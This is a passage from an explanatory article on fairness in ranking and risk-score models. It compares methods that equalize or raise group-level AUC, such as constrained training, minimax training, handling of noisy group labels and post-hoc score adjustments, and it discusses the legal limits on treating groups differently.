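The limit did not reduce the expert search's accuracy, but the original model's AUC was only 0.53, barely above the 0.5 of a random ranking. That model relied heavily on gender to predict expertise. It ranked female experts above male non-experts in 99% of pairs, but male experts above female non-experts in only 3%. The limit mainly stopped the model from using gender this way.

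Limiting the gap in ranking accuracy lowered AUC most in crime prediction, where AUC fell to 0.81 with a gap of 0.04. The training penalty of Beutel and colleagues kept an AUC of 0.91 there but left a gap of 0.10. Another method, which raises the lowest accuracy as far as possible, also reached a gap of 0.04 but with an AUC of 0.86, so the limit on the gap does not explain the whole fall to 0.81.

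In the training data of Wikipedia comments, 55% of those containing "gay" were toxic, compared with 9% of the others. Reweighting the comments to remove this imbalance cut the gap from 0.10 to 0.014 without lowering the AUC. Reweighting had no effect on the simulated lists, where the groups already had equal proportions of positives.

A model that meets a target gap in training may still exceed it on new data. The target was 0.01 in every row of the table, but the test gaps for the expert and crime data were well above it. The expert data covered only 48 search topics, which gave the model few examples to learn from.

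Measured losses also depend on whether the recorded outcomes are correct. In the earlier example of biased policing, suppose the groups are equally large and a developer closes the gap by replacing the score calibrated to arrests with one based on the warning sign alone. The overall AUC falls from 0.81 to 0.76 when measured against arrests but stays at 0.81 when measured against actual offending, so the apparent loss comes entirely from the arrest records.

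### Levelling down

Equalizing accuracy can mean making results worse for the group that was ranked more accurately, which philosophers call levelling down. This happened in the business search, where accuracy without a limit on the gap was 0.767 for chains and 0.706 for other businesses. With the limit, it was 0.715 and 0.712, so nearly all the change came from ranking chains less accurately. When Narasimhan and colleagues instead raised the lowest accuracy as far as possible, accuracy rose for both groups, to 0.804 and 0.733, but a gap of 0.07 remained.

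In another experiment on simulated data, they limited the differences both within and between groups:

| Better item from, worse item from | No limit | Limited differences | Lowest accuracies raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group, first group | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| First group, second group | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.93 |
| Second group, first group | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Second group, second group | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
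| Overall AUC | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.89 |

They describe the limits as lowering all four accuracies, but the lowest one rose. The model in the last column is more accurate than the limited model for every kind of pair, and both have the same largest remaining gap, 0.05.

*Minimax AUC Fairness* (Yang, Ko and colleagues, 2022) aims only to raise the lowest ranking accuracy. It argues that equal within-group AUCs and equal xAUCs are not enough, even together. If qualified women outrank unqualified women 80% of the time but unqualified men only 60% of the time, and the same holds with the sexes reversed, both criteria are met. Yet a qualified woman in a mostly male pool still has a poor chance of standing out. Ideally all four figures would be equal, but the paper's method maximizes the smallest.

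The algorithm gives each kind of pair a weight, initially equal to its share of all pairs. At each step it improves the model on the weighted pairs, then increases the weights most for the kinds of pair that the model ranks worst. Since the overall AUC is a weighted average of the AUCs for the four kinds of pair, raising one of them raises the overall AUC unless the others fall enough to offset the gain.

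On the Adult data, with women and men as the groups, minimax training lowered the overall AUC only from 0.902 to 0.901, and the lowest of the four group-level AUCs was about 95% of the highest. Training for exact equality produced similar ratios but a much lower overall AUC. On COMPAS and a credit card dataset, the minimax model had a higher overall AUC than the model trained for AUC alone. Yang and colleagues suggest that the minimax model may have benefited from extra training, because it started from the model trained for AUC alone.

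Minimax training can still reduce accuracy for some people. In an artificial example, it lowered the scores of one group's positives to help the other group. Yang and colleagues consider this acceptable because those scores were already high. The algorithm can also keep adding weight to pairs whose ranking cannot improve, as with the earlier group of borrowers whose similar risks limited any score to an AUC of 0.60. This may reduce accuracy for the other group.

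*MultiFair* (2025) describes a similar method for training medical diagnostic models. The method puts more emphasis on any group whose AUC falls below the average.

### Training with wrong group labels

All these training methods need to know which group each training case belongs to, and some records will be wrong. In *Preserving AUC Fairness in Learning with Noisy Protected Groups*, Wu, Lin and colleagues (2025) prove a limit on the resulting unfairness. Suppose no within-group or cross-group AUC for the recorded groups exceeds the overall AUC. If the errors leave the mix of groups unchanged, then no such AUC for the true groups can exceed the overall AUC by more than the share of pairs with at least one wrong group label. If 10% of group labels are wrong, that share is 19%, so the limit allows a gap of about 0.19.

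They therefore require the figures to be equal for every grouping that could be true, given an assumed error rate. To test this, they flipped some of the recorded labels in the training data. The gap in this table is the largest difference between any of the four figures and the overall AUC on the Adult data.

| Training method | 10% of labels flipped: AUC, gap | 50% of labels flipped: AUC, gap |
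|---|---|---|
| Overall AUC only | 0.916, 0.079 | 0.913, 0.077 |
| Minimax | 0.906, 0.035 | 0.901, 0.038 |
| Wu and colleagues | 0.906, 0.033 | 0.898, 0.032 |

The new method had the smallest gap at every level of error and on all three tabular datasets, but the last column is a reason for caution. Half the labels there are flipped at random, so with two groups a recorded label carries no information about the true group. Ordinary minimax training still halved the gap. Much of the improvement must therefore come from something other than the group labels, and the extra protection against errors adds little on these data.

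The method also needs an estimate of the error rate. Wu and colleagues used a model that matches pictures with descriptions to estimate a rate of 2% for a set of real and faked face videos. They have no equivalent for tabular data such as loan or court records.

### Adjusting a score that someone else built

An institution that buys a score often cannot retrain the model and can only adjust its output. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) tests six such adjustments on 168,550 student records from a public college in Ontario. The score predicts whether a student will succeed, and advisors contact students with low scores, so a struggling student with a high score never appears on an advisor's list.

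The adjustments moved these errors between groups without consistently reducing the disparities. Two of them favored groups that were already advantaged, because they identified disadvantaged groups by their size. McConvey and colleagues measured error rates at a threshold, not pairwise accuracy, and studied only one college. But the mistake resembles the one in the COMPAS test of *FairPOT*, where the group to help was selected by a formula that didn't account for how a high score affects people.

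Small gaps may be better left alone. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) reports on an adjustment applied to models in fields including lending, healthcare and education. The adjustment reduced the disparity in 9 of 14 cases where the groups' selection rates initially differed by more than 0.2, but increased it in 3 of 4 cases where they differed by less than 0.05. There were few cases, but the pattern makes sense because a small gap may be mostly chance, and correcting it can create a real one. The same caution applies to small xAUC gaps such as Framingham's.

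### Different treatment by group

A user who changes one group's scores has to know each person's group when making the decision. The change also amounts to setting a separate threshold for that group. After the COMPAS adjustment above, a court that released everyone with a new score above 0.50 would release black defendants with original scores above 0.43 and white defendants with original scores above 0.50.

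American law restricts adjusting scores by group in some of the areas where people use risk scores most. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust employment test scores, or use different cut-offs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate on several of the same grounds. A hiring vendor that applied the logistic change or *FairPOT* by race or sex would therefore take a serious legal risk, even if it aimed to help a disadvantaged group.

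Training with a limit on the differences between groups avoids part of the problem, because the developer needs group labels only during training if the model does not use them as an input. However, Narasimhan and colleagues used gender as an input to the expert search model and the share of black residents as an input to the crime model. Without those inputs, closing the gaps might have reduced accuracy more.

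A model that does not use group membership as an input may also rely on substitutes for it. If women in the training data more often studied part-time, the model can raise women's scores by rewarding part-time study. That helps men who studied part-time but not women who studied full-time. A court might object if the developer chose such a substitute deliberately.

Using group membership is easier to defend when it makes a score more accurate. The PREVENT equation for heart disease has separate versions for men and women, and adding sex to a model of reoffending would keep it from overstating women's risk. The logistic change to the COMPAS scores also uses group membership, but it makes a calibrated score less accurate to equalize ranking accuracy.
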